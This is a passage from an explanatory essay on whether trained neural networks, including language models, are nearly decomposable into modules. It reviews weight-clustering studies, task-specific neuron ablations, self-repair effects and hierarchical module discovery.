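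This agrees with Simon's remark that the choice of elementary parts depends on the inquiry. A researcher who wants to stop a model from writing in French may need to treat features as the parts, while an engineer who wants to make the model smaller may need whole layers. The network could be nearly decomposable into one kind of part but not the other. Divisions can still be better or worse for a given purpose, and researchers can compare them by how inaccurate the predictions based on them are.

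### A working test

A claim that a network is nearly decomposable should therefore specify the parts, the grouping, the measure of interaction and the inputs. The test is the sum of the absolute interactions between all pairs of parts in the same group, divided by the sum for all pairs in different groups. For the building with two rooms and four cubicles, with exchange rates as the measure, this ratio is 2/0.04 = 50 when ε is 0.01. It is 2/1.6 = 1.25 when ε is 0.4, the case where the rooms were modules but the building was not nearly decomposable.

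With many groups, the ratio of total interaction within groups to total interaction between them can be low even when the modules are clear. Suppose 100 parts form ten groups of ten. There are 450 pairs within groups and 4,500 between them, so if all pairs interacted equally, the ratio would be 0.1. A ratio of 1 would mean that pairs within groups interact ten times as strongly on average, which is clear evidence of modules. But the average part would still interact as much with the outside as with its own group, so researchers could not safely study one group while ignoring the others. To see whether there are modules at all, researchers should compare the ratio with that of random groups of the same sizes. They should then judge whether the modules are separate enough for the accuracy they need.

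Checking only pairs can mislead, as it did with the microprocessor, so a researcher should also remove whole groups, separately and together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eleven heads in GPT-2 small that help to choose the right name, some of which compensate when others are missing. Removing all eleven lowers the score by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For a random set of eleven heads, the combined effect is roughly equal to the sum. This shows that the eleven heads interact strongly with one another, but not how strongly they interact with the rest of the model.

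Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured an interaction of that second kind for a larger circuit of 26 heads on the same task. Replacing the activity of those heads lowered the score by 4.75, and replacing that of the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If the two groups were independent, replacing all 144 would lower the score by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68. The interaction of about −2.5 is larger in magnitude than the effect of replacing the 118 heads alone, so someone who studied the circuit and the remaining heads separately would badly mispredict what happens when both change. This is evidence against near-decomposability for one division of one small model on one task, with replacement activity from sentences chosen to disrupt it. The interaction cannot be combined with the figures for the eleven heads to give a ratio, because the groups and the experiments differ.

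## Whether the weights of trained networks form clusters

The interaction measured in GPT-2 small concerns one circuit and one task. Testing a whole network for structural modularity takes much less computation and requires no inputs. A researcher can treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as links, and look for groups of neurons that are strongly linked to each other and weakly linked to everything else. The strength of a link is the weight's absolute value, so −0.7 counts as much as 0.7.

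### The normalised cut

The usual score for a grouping is the *normalised cut*. Each group contributes the total strength of the links that leave it, divided by the group's volume, and the normalised cut is the sum of these fractions. A group's volume is the total strength of the links attached to each of its neurons, so a link inside the group counts twice, once for each end.

Suppose six neurons form two triangles with links of 1, and a single link of 0.1 joins the triangles. Each triangle has a volume of 6.1, of which 0.1 comes from the link to the other triangle, so the cut is 2 × 0.1/6.1, or about 0.03. Now suppose every neuron instead has a link of 1 to each of the other five. However the neurons are split into two groups of three, each group has a volume of 15, of which 9 comes from links to the other group, so the cut is 2 × 9/15, or 1.2.

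Dividing the cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's link strength that leaves the group. This share is 1.6 per cent for the triangles and 60 per cent for the fully connected neurons. For the building with two rooms and four cubicles, it is 2 per cent when ε is 0.01 and 44 per cent when ε is 0.4, which was too high for near-decomposability.

A network has far too many possible groupings to try them all, so researchers use *spectral clustering*, which finds a grouping with a low cut in four steps:

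1. Write the link strengths in a matrix and divide each row by its sum. Multiplying this matrix by a list of numbers, one per neuron, replaces each neuron's number with a weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
2. Choose a number of groups, *k*, and find the *k* patterns (eigenvectors) that this averaging changes least.
3. Describe each neuron by its *k* values in those patterns.
4. Sort the neurons into *k* groups so that neurons with similar values are together.

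For the two triangles, the first pattern has the same value everywhere. The second has the values 1, 1 and 0.94 in one triangle and −0.94, −1 and −1 in the other, so the last step separates the triangles. In a heated building, the corresponding patterns are the ones that change slowly, such as the temperature difference between two rooms, and the method would find the rooms. The method does not guarantee the lowest possible cut, so a better grouping may exist even when the result is poor.

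### Trained networks against shuffled copies

Daniel Filan and colleagues began this line of work with *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They trained small networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, to classify images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or objects and animals (CIFAR-10). They then trained each network further while pruning it (removing the smallest weights) until only a tenth of the weights remained. They pruned the networks because pressure to minimise connections may be what makes biological systems modular.

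They divided each network into four clusters and compared its cut with those of 320 copies made by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer. Each copy has the same weights in every layer, so a lower cut in the trained network must come from how training and pruning arranged them. All ten Fashion-MNIST networks had a lower cut than all 320 of their copies, as did seven of the ten MNIST networks but only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than all their copies. The CIFAR-10 networks were also poor classifiers, with an accuracy of 42 per cent, compared with 98 for MNIST and 89 for Fashion-MNIST.

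Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, made the clusters clearer. This was surprising because dropout should encourage a neuron to spread its weights over many inputs. Of 30 networks trained with dropout, 29 had clearer clusters than all their copies.

The differences were small, however. In the Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout, an average of 47 per cent of a cluster's link strength went outside the cluster, compared with 50 per cent in the shuffled copies. The paper calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

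*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to more kinds of network, using 12 clusters and 50 or 100 shuffled copies. The earlier results held for small networks of the original type. Results were mixed for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. None of the 40 small pruned ones had a lower cut than all its shuffled copies, and larger ones trained on CIFAR-10 did so reliably only with both pruning and dropout. But six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each had a lower cut than at least 99 of 100 copies, even though nobody had pruned them or trained them to be modular.

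Converted into shares, some of the results from the two papers are:

| Network | Clusters | Link strength leaving an average cluster | Same for shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, pruned** | 4 | 50.0% | 51.1% |
| **Fashion-MNIST, pruned** | 4 | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| **Fashion-MNIST, pruned, with dropout** | 4 | 43.2% | 50.3% |
| **CIFAR-10, pruned** | 4 | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| **VGG-16 (ImageNet)** | 12 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
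| **ResNet-50 (ImageNet)** | 12 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| **Inception-V3 (ImageNet)** | 12 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Some training methods produced networks that were far less clustered than their shuffled copies. One was L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of the weights and drives many of them towards zero. In pruned MNIST networks trained this way, 84 per cent of the link strength left an average cluster, against 23 per cent in the copies. Shuffling may have cut small groups of neurons off from the rest, which would lower the copies' cut without producing meaningful modules. Filan and colleagues found some trained networks whose cuts were close to zero because a few neurons were almost disconnected, and they discarded those networks and trained new ones.

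They also tested whether clusters come from learning or from the training procedure alone. Twenty networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels could not learn the labels, and none was more clustered than all its shuffled copies. With only 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clustered than their copies. Clustering also depended on the task. One dataset put two digits side by side and asked for the last digit of their sum, so that a network could process each half separately. After pruning, networks trained on it were more clustered, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks trained on pairs of the same digit.

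### Clusters that come from the layout

The number of clusters can change the result. With two clusters instead of four, none of the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* was significantly more clustered than its copies. Yet the cut was very low, at 0.33 for MNIST, so on average only 17 per cent of a cluster's link strength led outside it.

The network's layout can explain this. Links join only neighbouring layers, so a group of several adjacent whole layers contains all the links between those layers. If all weights were equal, putting the input and first hidden layer in one group and the rest in the other would give a cut of 0.34. The two clusters are therefore probably little more than the early and late parts of the network, which the shuffled copies also have.

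Such a division is useless for studying one group while ignoring the other, because the late group receives all its information about the image from the early group, even though most of the weights lie inside the groups. The low shares for ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 may arise similarly, since their shuffled copies score almost the same. Filan and colleagues suggest that Inception-V3's low cut comes from its modular architecture.

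### What the clusters do

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether the clusters have distinct functions. They compared each cluster's neurons in a single layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. In one test, they removed each group and measured the drop in accuracy. In another, they optimised an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate all the neurons in a group, they probably respond to related features.

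Unusually many clusters were important, but the typical cluster often was not. In VGG-16, removing a cluster did more damage on average than removing a random group, while in a similar network trained on CIFAR-10 it did less. The clusters responded to common features more reliably than random groups did. Removing a cluster usually affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group, so the clusters did not specialise in particular classes, such as dogs or aeroplanes.

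Hod and colleagues also clustered neurons by correlations in their activity instead of by the weights, and these clusters did about as well as the weight-based ones. This is decent evidence that the weights contain some information about which neurons work together. But the removals do not show that the clusters are nearly independent, because they measured how much each cluster matters, not whether its effect depends on the state of the others.

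In a 2020 paper, Filan and colleagues removed pairs of groups of neurons from a single network trained on Fashion-MNIST and checked whether each group still mattered when the other was missing. Groups in different layers of the same cluster appeared to pass information to one another, as one would expect if the clusters were real. They described this work as preliminary.

### More clustered than chance

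A lower cut than every shuffled copy shows that a network's weights are not arranged at random. It doesn't measure how separate the clusters are, because even a tiny difference can be statistically significant in a large network. ResNet-50's cut was 60 standard deviations below the average of its shuffled copies, but the difference was only half a percentage point of link strength.

Near-decomposability depends on the absolute share of link strength that leaves a cluster. In the Fashion-MNIST networks trained with dropout, which had the clearest clusters of the original experiments, an average of 43 per cent left each cluster. This is about the same share as in the building with ε at 0.4, and more than 20 times the share with ε at 0.01. If links were unrelated to the clusters, 75 per cent of their strength would leave each of four equal groups, so the networks do have some structure. But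 most of this structure comes from the layout and the pruning, since the share in the shuffled copies is only 50 per cent.

These shares would be stronger evidence against near-decomposability if weights measured influence well. One problem is that rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its weights but not the network's outputs. Consider a network divided into two groups, each with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The weight from each input to the other group's hidden neuron is 0.1, and every other weight is 1. The normalised cut is 0.71. Multiplying the hidden neurons' incoming weights by 10 and dividing their outgoing weights by 10 lowers it to 0.20. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be more clustered, they normalised each hidden neuron's incoming weights so that a lower cut would be meaningful, but their basic measure uses the weights without normalising them.

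The graph also leaves out the inputs, so a strong link from a neuron that is almost always inactive adds as much to the cut as an equally strong link from a neuron that is active on every image. Taking absolute values also hides cancellation between positive and negative contributions, and in the tiny language model that Turner and colleagues studied, a weight's size was a poor predictor of its effect. The influence between clusters could therefore be much weaker or much stronger than the cut suggests.

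### Transformers

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, applied the same kind of test to DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. Zhang treated each of the model's 12 feedforward blocks as a separate graph, divided it into 12 clusters and compared the cut with those of 20 shuffled copies. On average, the cut was 0.27 lower than in the copies, or about 2 percentage points of link strength per cluster. The difference was 0.45 in the first three blocks and 0.12 in the last. Removing 70 per cent of the weights doubled the average difference to 0.54, and removing 90 per cent raised it to 1.03.

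The model's computation did not become simpler as its weights became more clustered. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for a circuit, a small set of parts that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class while all other parts stayed at their average activity. These circuits contained 15.0 per cent of the parts in the original model and 15.6 to 15.9 per cent in the pruned versions, where they overlapped at least as much. The circuits do seem to contain what each class depends on. In a model that Zhang pruned without further training, restoring the removed weights inside a class's circuit undid 93 per cent of the damage, compared with at most 42 per cent for the same number of weights elsewhere.

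This is good evidence that clustered weights are a poor guide to how a model computes its answers, though it comes from a preprint, and a language model wrote and ran the code for the experiments. The clustering result is narrower, since it leaves out the attention heads and the links between blocks. It also treats single coordinates of the residual stream as nodes, even though these coordinates may have no special meaning. Zhang gives the difference from shuffled copies but not the cut itself, so it is unclear how separate the clusters are.

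No comparable measurement appears to exist for language models. Recent studies of these models mostly build their graphs from something other than the raw weights. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) groups units whose activity is correlated. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attention heads in the Qwen3 models by how their operations combine, and finds that the heads are more integrated in the middle layers.

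*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links two of GPT-2's 144 attention heads if the analysis selects at least one of three possible channels between them. It finds five groups among the 133 heads in the main connected part of the graph, with a modularity score of 0.283. This score is the share of link strength inside groups minus the share expected if each head kept its total link strength but was linked to random heads. If the heads have similar numbers of links, about half the link strength is inside the groups. A random graph with this many heads and links would probably score about as high, because an algorithm that searches for the best grouping finds some modularity even in random graphs. Still, the groups are not arbitrary, since ten runs from different starting points all put the five induction heads, which help the model continue repeated text, in the same group.

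## Whether separate tasks use separate neurons, and whether the groups nest

Clusters in a network's weights need not correspond to separate tasks. To find out whether tasks use separate parts of the network, researchers can identify the parts that one task depends on and check whether other tasks depend on them too.

### Masks that isolate one task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for the weights that a task needs. They trained a network on a whole problem, froze its weights, and then chose one subtask and learned a *mask* that keeps or removes each weight. Each weight starts with a 90 per cent probability of being kept. At every step, the procedure draws random masks from these probabilities, tests the masked network on the subtask, and adjusts the probabilities to improve its performance. A penalty pushes all the probabilities down,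 so weights that don't help are removed. The mask can't rescale weights, because rescaling might create a new function instead of finding an existing one.

In one experiment, networks that learned to add and multiply numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both, relied on partly different weights for each operation. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. When an ordinary layered network kept only its addition weights, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

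In another experiment, networks computed two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, from separate inputs. The networks could have used the same weights for both sums, but they learned addition twice. When Csordás and colleagues removed every weight in the mask for *a* + *b*, the layered network's accuracy on that sum fell from 100 to 20 per cent, while its accuracy on *c* + *d* fell only to 94 per cent. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input in steps and carries a memory between them, accuracy after the removal was 2 per cent on *a* + *b* and 100 per cent on *c* + *d*.

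These two groups of weights are nearly independent, though this was easy to achieve because each sum had its own inputs and outputs. The layered network also received only one pair of numbers at a time, so the experiment could not show whether the two additions interfere with each other. The LSTM received both pairs together, so its result is stronger.

A network that learns the same operation twice is harder to explain. Simon's array of letters could be described briefly because the same blocks recurred, but two separately learned adders may work differently, so an investigator would have to check both.

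Csordás and colleagues also found weights that mattered for only one class in networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues, by contrast, had found that clusters of neurons did not specialise in classes. Both results can be true, because the weights specific to one class may be spread across many clusters.

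### Forty-six tasks in six language models

The largest study of this kind on language models is by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They chose 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain:

- **Language**, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.
- **Formal reasoning**, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code.
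- **Physical reasoning**, such as whether an object floats or sinks.
- **Social reasoning**, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The neurons they studied are those in the feedforward blocks, and each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them.

Every task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". To measure one neuron's effect, a researcher could run the model on the first prompt, give the neuron the activity it has on the second, and see how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" falls. Doing this for every neuron would take more than a million runs per pair. *Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once:

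1. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activity at the end of the prompt.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's preference with respect to each neuron's activity.
3. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its two activities.
4. Add up the results over all the pairs in the task, and rank the neurons.

Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and the preference for "are" rises by 0.2 per unit of activity. Its score for this pair is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it responds equally to both prompts, or if it detects the plural but doesn't influence the verb.

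The estimate assumes that a neuron's effect grows in proportion to the change in its activity. This assumption failed for the photograph of a bicycle, where changing the window neuron had an effect only when the change was large. Han and colleagues therefore used the scores only to select neurons, which they then tested by ablation.

For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. This means that, on average, two tasks share about 23 per cent of their top neurons if they are in the same domain and about 6 per cent if they are not.

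For the ablations, they took the top neurons for one task and ran the model on another, replacing those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points if the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points if they were not. The averages by domain are:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop from ablating the domain's own neurons | Drop in other domains from the same ablation | Drop from ablating other domains' neurons |
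|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Language** | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| **Formal reasoning** | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| **Physical reasoning** | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
| **Social reasoning** | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

Language is the most separate domain. The evidence for social reasoning is much weaker, since its within-domain drop is not statistically significantly different from either cross-domain drop. The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. Some of its tasks are close variants, such as addition in digits and addition in words. If the four domains counted equally, the average within-domain drop would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

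The main pattern appeared in all six models. Han and colleagues illustrate it by asking one of the Qwen models how heat changes a rubber band. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors when they set its language neurons to zero, and it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when they instead set its physical reasoning neurons to zero. This is a double dissociation, but it is a single example, and they removed the top 5 per cent of neurons for it instead of the top 0.1 per cent.

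Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the neurons might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups by neuron overlap and compared these groups with the four domains. The agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Sorting the tasks by prompt similarity gave at most 0.39, so wording explains only part of the pattern.

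Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It usually preferred the same answer for both prompts in a reasoning pair, and got both right in 3 to 9 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times overlap across them, but this fell to 1.6 times when the language tasks were excluded. They conclude that the separation depends on a model being able to solve the tasks. The comparison supports this, but GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so it can't separate the effect of ability from that of size. They also describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but on their measure the weakest effect in a large model is less than twice as strong (0.68 standard deviations against 0.37).

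### Beyond the most important neurons

The separation is less sharp when the lists include more neurons. The overlaps in the next table are averages over six models. The ablation results come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains weighted equally.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy drop within domains | Accuracy drop across domains |
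|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top 0.05%** | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| **Top 0.1%** | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| **Top 1%** | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| **Top 5%** | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Han and colleagues present this as a robustness check, and the difference between domains is statistically significant at every threshold. But the size of the effect across domains matters more for near-decomposability. Someone who studied physical reasoning and ignored the top 5 per cent of neurons for other kinds of task would leave out neurons that could change accuracy by many points.

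Some of the increase in overlap is inevitable, because larger lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists, each containing 5 per cent of the neurons, would overlap by about 2.6 per cent, a quarter of the actual overlap across domains. Random lists of 0.1 per cent would overlap by only 0.05 per cent, a sixtieth of the actual 3.0 per cent. Domains therefore share even their most important neurons far more often than random selection would produce. However, random selection is an easy baseline to exceed, since important neurons may be concentrated in certain layers.

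The ablation method also affects how important the selected neurons appear. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating formal reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points when Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with activity from the alternative prompt, but by only 8.0 points when they replaced it with each neuron's average activity. For physical reasoning, the drops were 14.9 and 1.8 points. Activity from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas average activity mostly removes information.

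For example, suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the score of the right answer. If a researcher makes six of them add 1 to the wrong answer instead, the wrong answer wins by 6 to 4. If the researcher silences the six, the right answer still wins by 4 to 0. The selected neurons strongly influence their domain, but the smaller drops from silencing suggest that neurons outside the top 0.1 per cent carry enough information to solve most of the problems.

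### Circuits for grammar and reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared formal language tasks, which concern grammar and word meaning, with functional ones, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connections between attention heads and feedforward blocks, that kept at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when the rest of the model received activity from an alternative prompt.

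The circuits provide little support for a separate language module. Pairs of formal tasks had a median overlap of 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for pairs of functional tasks and 11 per cent for mixed pairs. Three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects overlapped by 27 per cent on average. Finding a country's capital and finding a capital's country overlapped by 43 per cent.

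Every circuit included every feedforward block (also called an MLP), and Hanna and colleagues call this shared part an "MLP backbone". Leaving it out shrank each circuit to half its size or less, but the median overlap between tasks fell only from 11 to 10 per cent. Two tasks can use the same block but different neurons inside it, so the backbone is consistent with the separate neurons that Han and colleagues found. But because every circuit shares the feedforward blocks, they are too coarse to be the modules in this case.

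Hanna and colleagues found clearer separation when they ran one task's circuit on another task. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is the result when all activity comes from the alternative prompt and 1 is the full model's result. The median score was 0.11 when both tasks were formal and 0.14 when both were functional. Across the two kinds of task, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. By this measure, the circuits formed separate formal and functional groups, but a circuit usually did badly even on other tasks in its own group.

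The two studies are hard to compare directly because Han and colleagues used larger models, examined only neurons in feedforward blocks, and separated kinds of reasoning that Hanna and colleagues combined. The lists of top neurons are also much smaller than a working mechanism. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole heads and blocks instead of connections, they needed about a quarter of the model.

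### Separate neurons can still interact

Attribution patching tends to miss computation that all tasks share. Suppose a neuron detects that the prompt is a question, and every task depends on it. If both prompts in each pair are questions, the neuron's activity is the same for both, and its score is zero. Han and colleagues also measured activity only at the end of the prompt and left out attention heads, so their scores don't include computation at earlier words or in the heads. Two tasks could therefore share a lot of processing and still have almost separate lists of top neurons.

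Even without shared neurons, the groups could strongly affect one another, like the parts of the Watt governor. Han and colleagues give the example of predicting a word near the end of a detective novel, where the model may have to follow the sentence, deduce who is guilty, infer a motive and work out the path of a bullet. Such a text would test interaction well because the groups have to combine their results, but the 46 tasks mostly test one domain at a time.

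To measure the interaction, researchers would have to ablate neurons from two domains separately and then together. For physical reasoning, the average drops of 16.0 points within the domain and 4.2 across domains add up to 20.2, so a joint drop of, for example, 35 points would indicate a large dependence. Han and colleagues do not report ablating two domains together, so their results are good evidence of specialisation but do not test near-decomposability. Such a test should also use the model's preference between answers, because accuracy cannot fall below zero and this limit alone could prevent large drops from adding up.

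### Compensation after ablation

Effects may also fail to add up because one part compensates for another. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how much the score fell.

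For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer may also disrupt later layers that use its output. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 led layer 20 to raise the answer's score more than it normally did. Some later feedforward blocks, which usually lower the preferred answer's score, also lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, but note that it is usually incomplete.

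This could mislead a researcher. Suppose layer A adds 10 to the right answer's score and layer B adds 2, but B adds 9 if A is missing. Removing A lowers the score by 3, from 12 to 9, and removing B lowers it by 2. Removing both lowers it by 12, which is 7 more than the two separate losses combined. If B added nothing while A was working and compensated completely when A was missing, removing either one alone would not change the score, as with parts A and B in the opening example.

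McGrath and colleagues measured only single ablations in these examples, so their results don't show how large such joint losses are. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured one directly in GPT-2 small, where removing eleven heads together lowered the score by almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Something similar could happen between domains in the models that Han and colleagues studied, where a small drop after one ablation may mean only that other neurons took over.

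McGrath and colleagues also found some evidence for near-decomposability. In their examples, ablating an attention layer had little effect on what later attention layers contributed, except for the one that compensated. They describe the layers as "relatively loosely coupled". Researchers could handle a few strong dependencies among many weak ones if they could find them, for instance by treating layers 18 and 20 as one part.

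*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) later studied such compensation, now generally called *self-repair*. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related dependence in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, a layer's output partly cancels that of the layer just before it. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows pointing the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. The average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, mostly because of the first two thirds of each model. Layers further apart did not cancel each other on average.

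This cancellation develops during training. In one model, it was absent after 5 per cent of training and had begun to appear by 21 per cent. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. The two layers therefore depend on each other during normal operation, not only after damage.

The correction makes single layers poor candidates for modules in these models, because the next layer removes part of what each layer writes. Its consequences for groups of neurons are less clear. The groups could still be nearly independent if the neurons that correct each task's neurons are mainly in the same group, but correcting neurons that serve every task would link all the groups. Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers and their attention and feedforward parts, so their measurements cannot distinguish between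 these cases.

### Whether the groups nest

Simon's hierarchy requires each specialised group to consist of smaller groups. Han and colleagues found a pattern that resembles this. Arithmetic tasks in different formats used many of the same neurons, and arithmetic shared more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning. One could imagine an arithmetic module and a code module inside a larger one for formal reasoning.

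Their clustering is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the method produces a tree for any set of tasks. It joins the most similar tasks first, then joins the resulting groups into larger ones. Han and colleagues cut the tree into four groups and checked those against the four domains, but did not test the smaller branches in the same way. In addition, the tree groups tasks rather than neurons.

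We cannot tell how the neurons are arranged from the overlaps between pairs of tasks alone. Suppose three tasks each use 100 neurons, and every pair shares 20. All three tasks might share the same 20, which could then be a core module, with a separate group of 80 for each task. Or each pair might share a different 20, with no neuron common to all three. In both cases, each pair shares 20 of the 180 neurons used by either task, or 11 per cent. In the second case, the tasks' groups overlap like the departments and projects of the hypothetical firm, without one containing another.

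Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped the neurons in three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded how active each neuron was on 7,000 texts, including code, mathematics, translations and stories. Their algorithm divides the neurons and the texts into the same number of groups and pairs each group of neurons with a group of texts. It then moves neurons and texts between groups, one at a time, to raise the neurons' average activity on the texts paired with their group while keeping the groups similar in size.

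Yu and colleagues repeated this with 5, 10, 15 and 20 groups, and named the modules by having a language model summarise the texts that activated each one most. With 10 groups, the 3-billion-parameter model had a module for algorithmic programming. With 20, it had several programming modules, including one for analysing and debugging code and another for software and system programming. A general writing module was similarly replaced by modules for creative, formal and professional writing. They describe this as a functional hierarchy.

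The modules contain information about the texts. With the largest model divided into 10 modules, a simple classifier using only each module's average activity identified which of seven categories a new text belonged to 75 per cent of the time. But the best standard clustering method in the comparison reached 73 per cent, so this result barely favours this division over the others.

The hierarchy is also partly a result of the method. When the number of groups doubles and all of them have to stay similar in size, large groups must break up, even if the neurons have no natural subdivisions. Yu and colleagues infer the splits from the modules' names and a coloured map of the neurons. They don't report how many neurons in the smaller programming modules came from the larger one. The groups would nest if nearly all of them did, but not if many came from the mathematics or writing modules, even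 though the names would still fit a hierarchy.

Their method cannot discover overlapping modules either, because it assigns every neuron to exactly one group. They introduced this rule to identify each neuron's main function, and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards. This simplification is reasonable, but it assumes that modules don't overlap rather than testing whether they do. A module might also consist of directions spread over many neurons, which no grouping of neurons would reveal.

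More importantly, Yu and colleagues observed activity without changing it. They interpret a module's low activity on other modules' texts as a sign of "minimal interactions", but modules that are active on different texts can still affect each other. For instance, a module whose activity is usually low might take over when another fails.

Showing that a hierarchy is real would require measuring how strongly parts interact at each level. In a network with modules for arithmetic and code inside a larger module for formal reasoning, parts of the arithmetic module should interact most strongly with one another, much less with the code module, and less still with a separate module for physical reasoning. The method for finding modules should allow them to overlap, so that it can find groups that don't nest. The same grouping should also predict the effects of ablation on tasks that weren't used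 to find it.

Testing the top level of such a hierarchy would be feasible. Twenty modules form 190 pairs, so removing each module alone and each pair together would take 210 ablations on a chosen set of texts. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with the smaller groups inside each module.

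## Modules that appear only after a change of coordinates

The studies of weights and tasks mostly treated neurons, attention heads or layers as the parts. A network could fail all of their tests and still contain nearly independent modules if each module used directions in activation space that run across many neurons. A 45-degree rotation made two separate channels look strongly coupled, and the opposite rotation would reveal them again. Researchers have begun to search for coordinates that reveal such modules in trained networks.

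### Shared neurons and real interference

Superposition spreads features across neurons. If one feature in the earlier pentagon of five features in two neurons points along the first neuron, that neuron carries part of all five features, and the second carries part of four. Removing either neuron damages at least four features, so an ablation study would find no neuron that serves only one. Yet the features could belong to five unrelated computations that rarely run at the same time.

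Interference can cause errors when two features are present together. If two features that are not neighbours in the pentagon are both fully on, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along the feature between them. The readings are then 0.19 for each present feature and 0.62 for the absent one. Suppose the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading, which is just enough to remove the false readings from any single feature, and then applies a ReLU. Only the absent feature now has a positive output. Neither present feature would have caused this error alone, so the two interact.

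No change of coordinates can remove this interference, because two numbers cannot record five independent amounts. But the interference can be rare. If the five features are active independently, each on 10 per cent of inputs, two or more coincide on about 8 per cent of inputs. If each is active on 1 per cent, two or more coincide on about one input in a thousand. The features would then look almost independent on average, but interference would still cause errors on the inputs where they coincide.

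### Reordering, rotating and skewing

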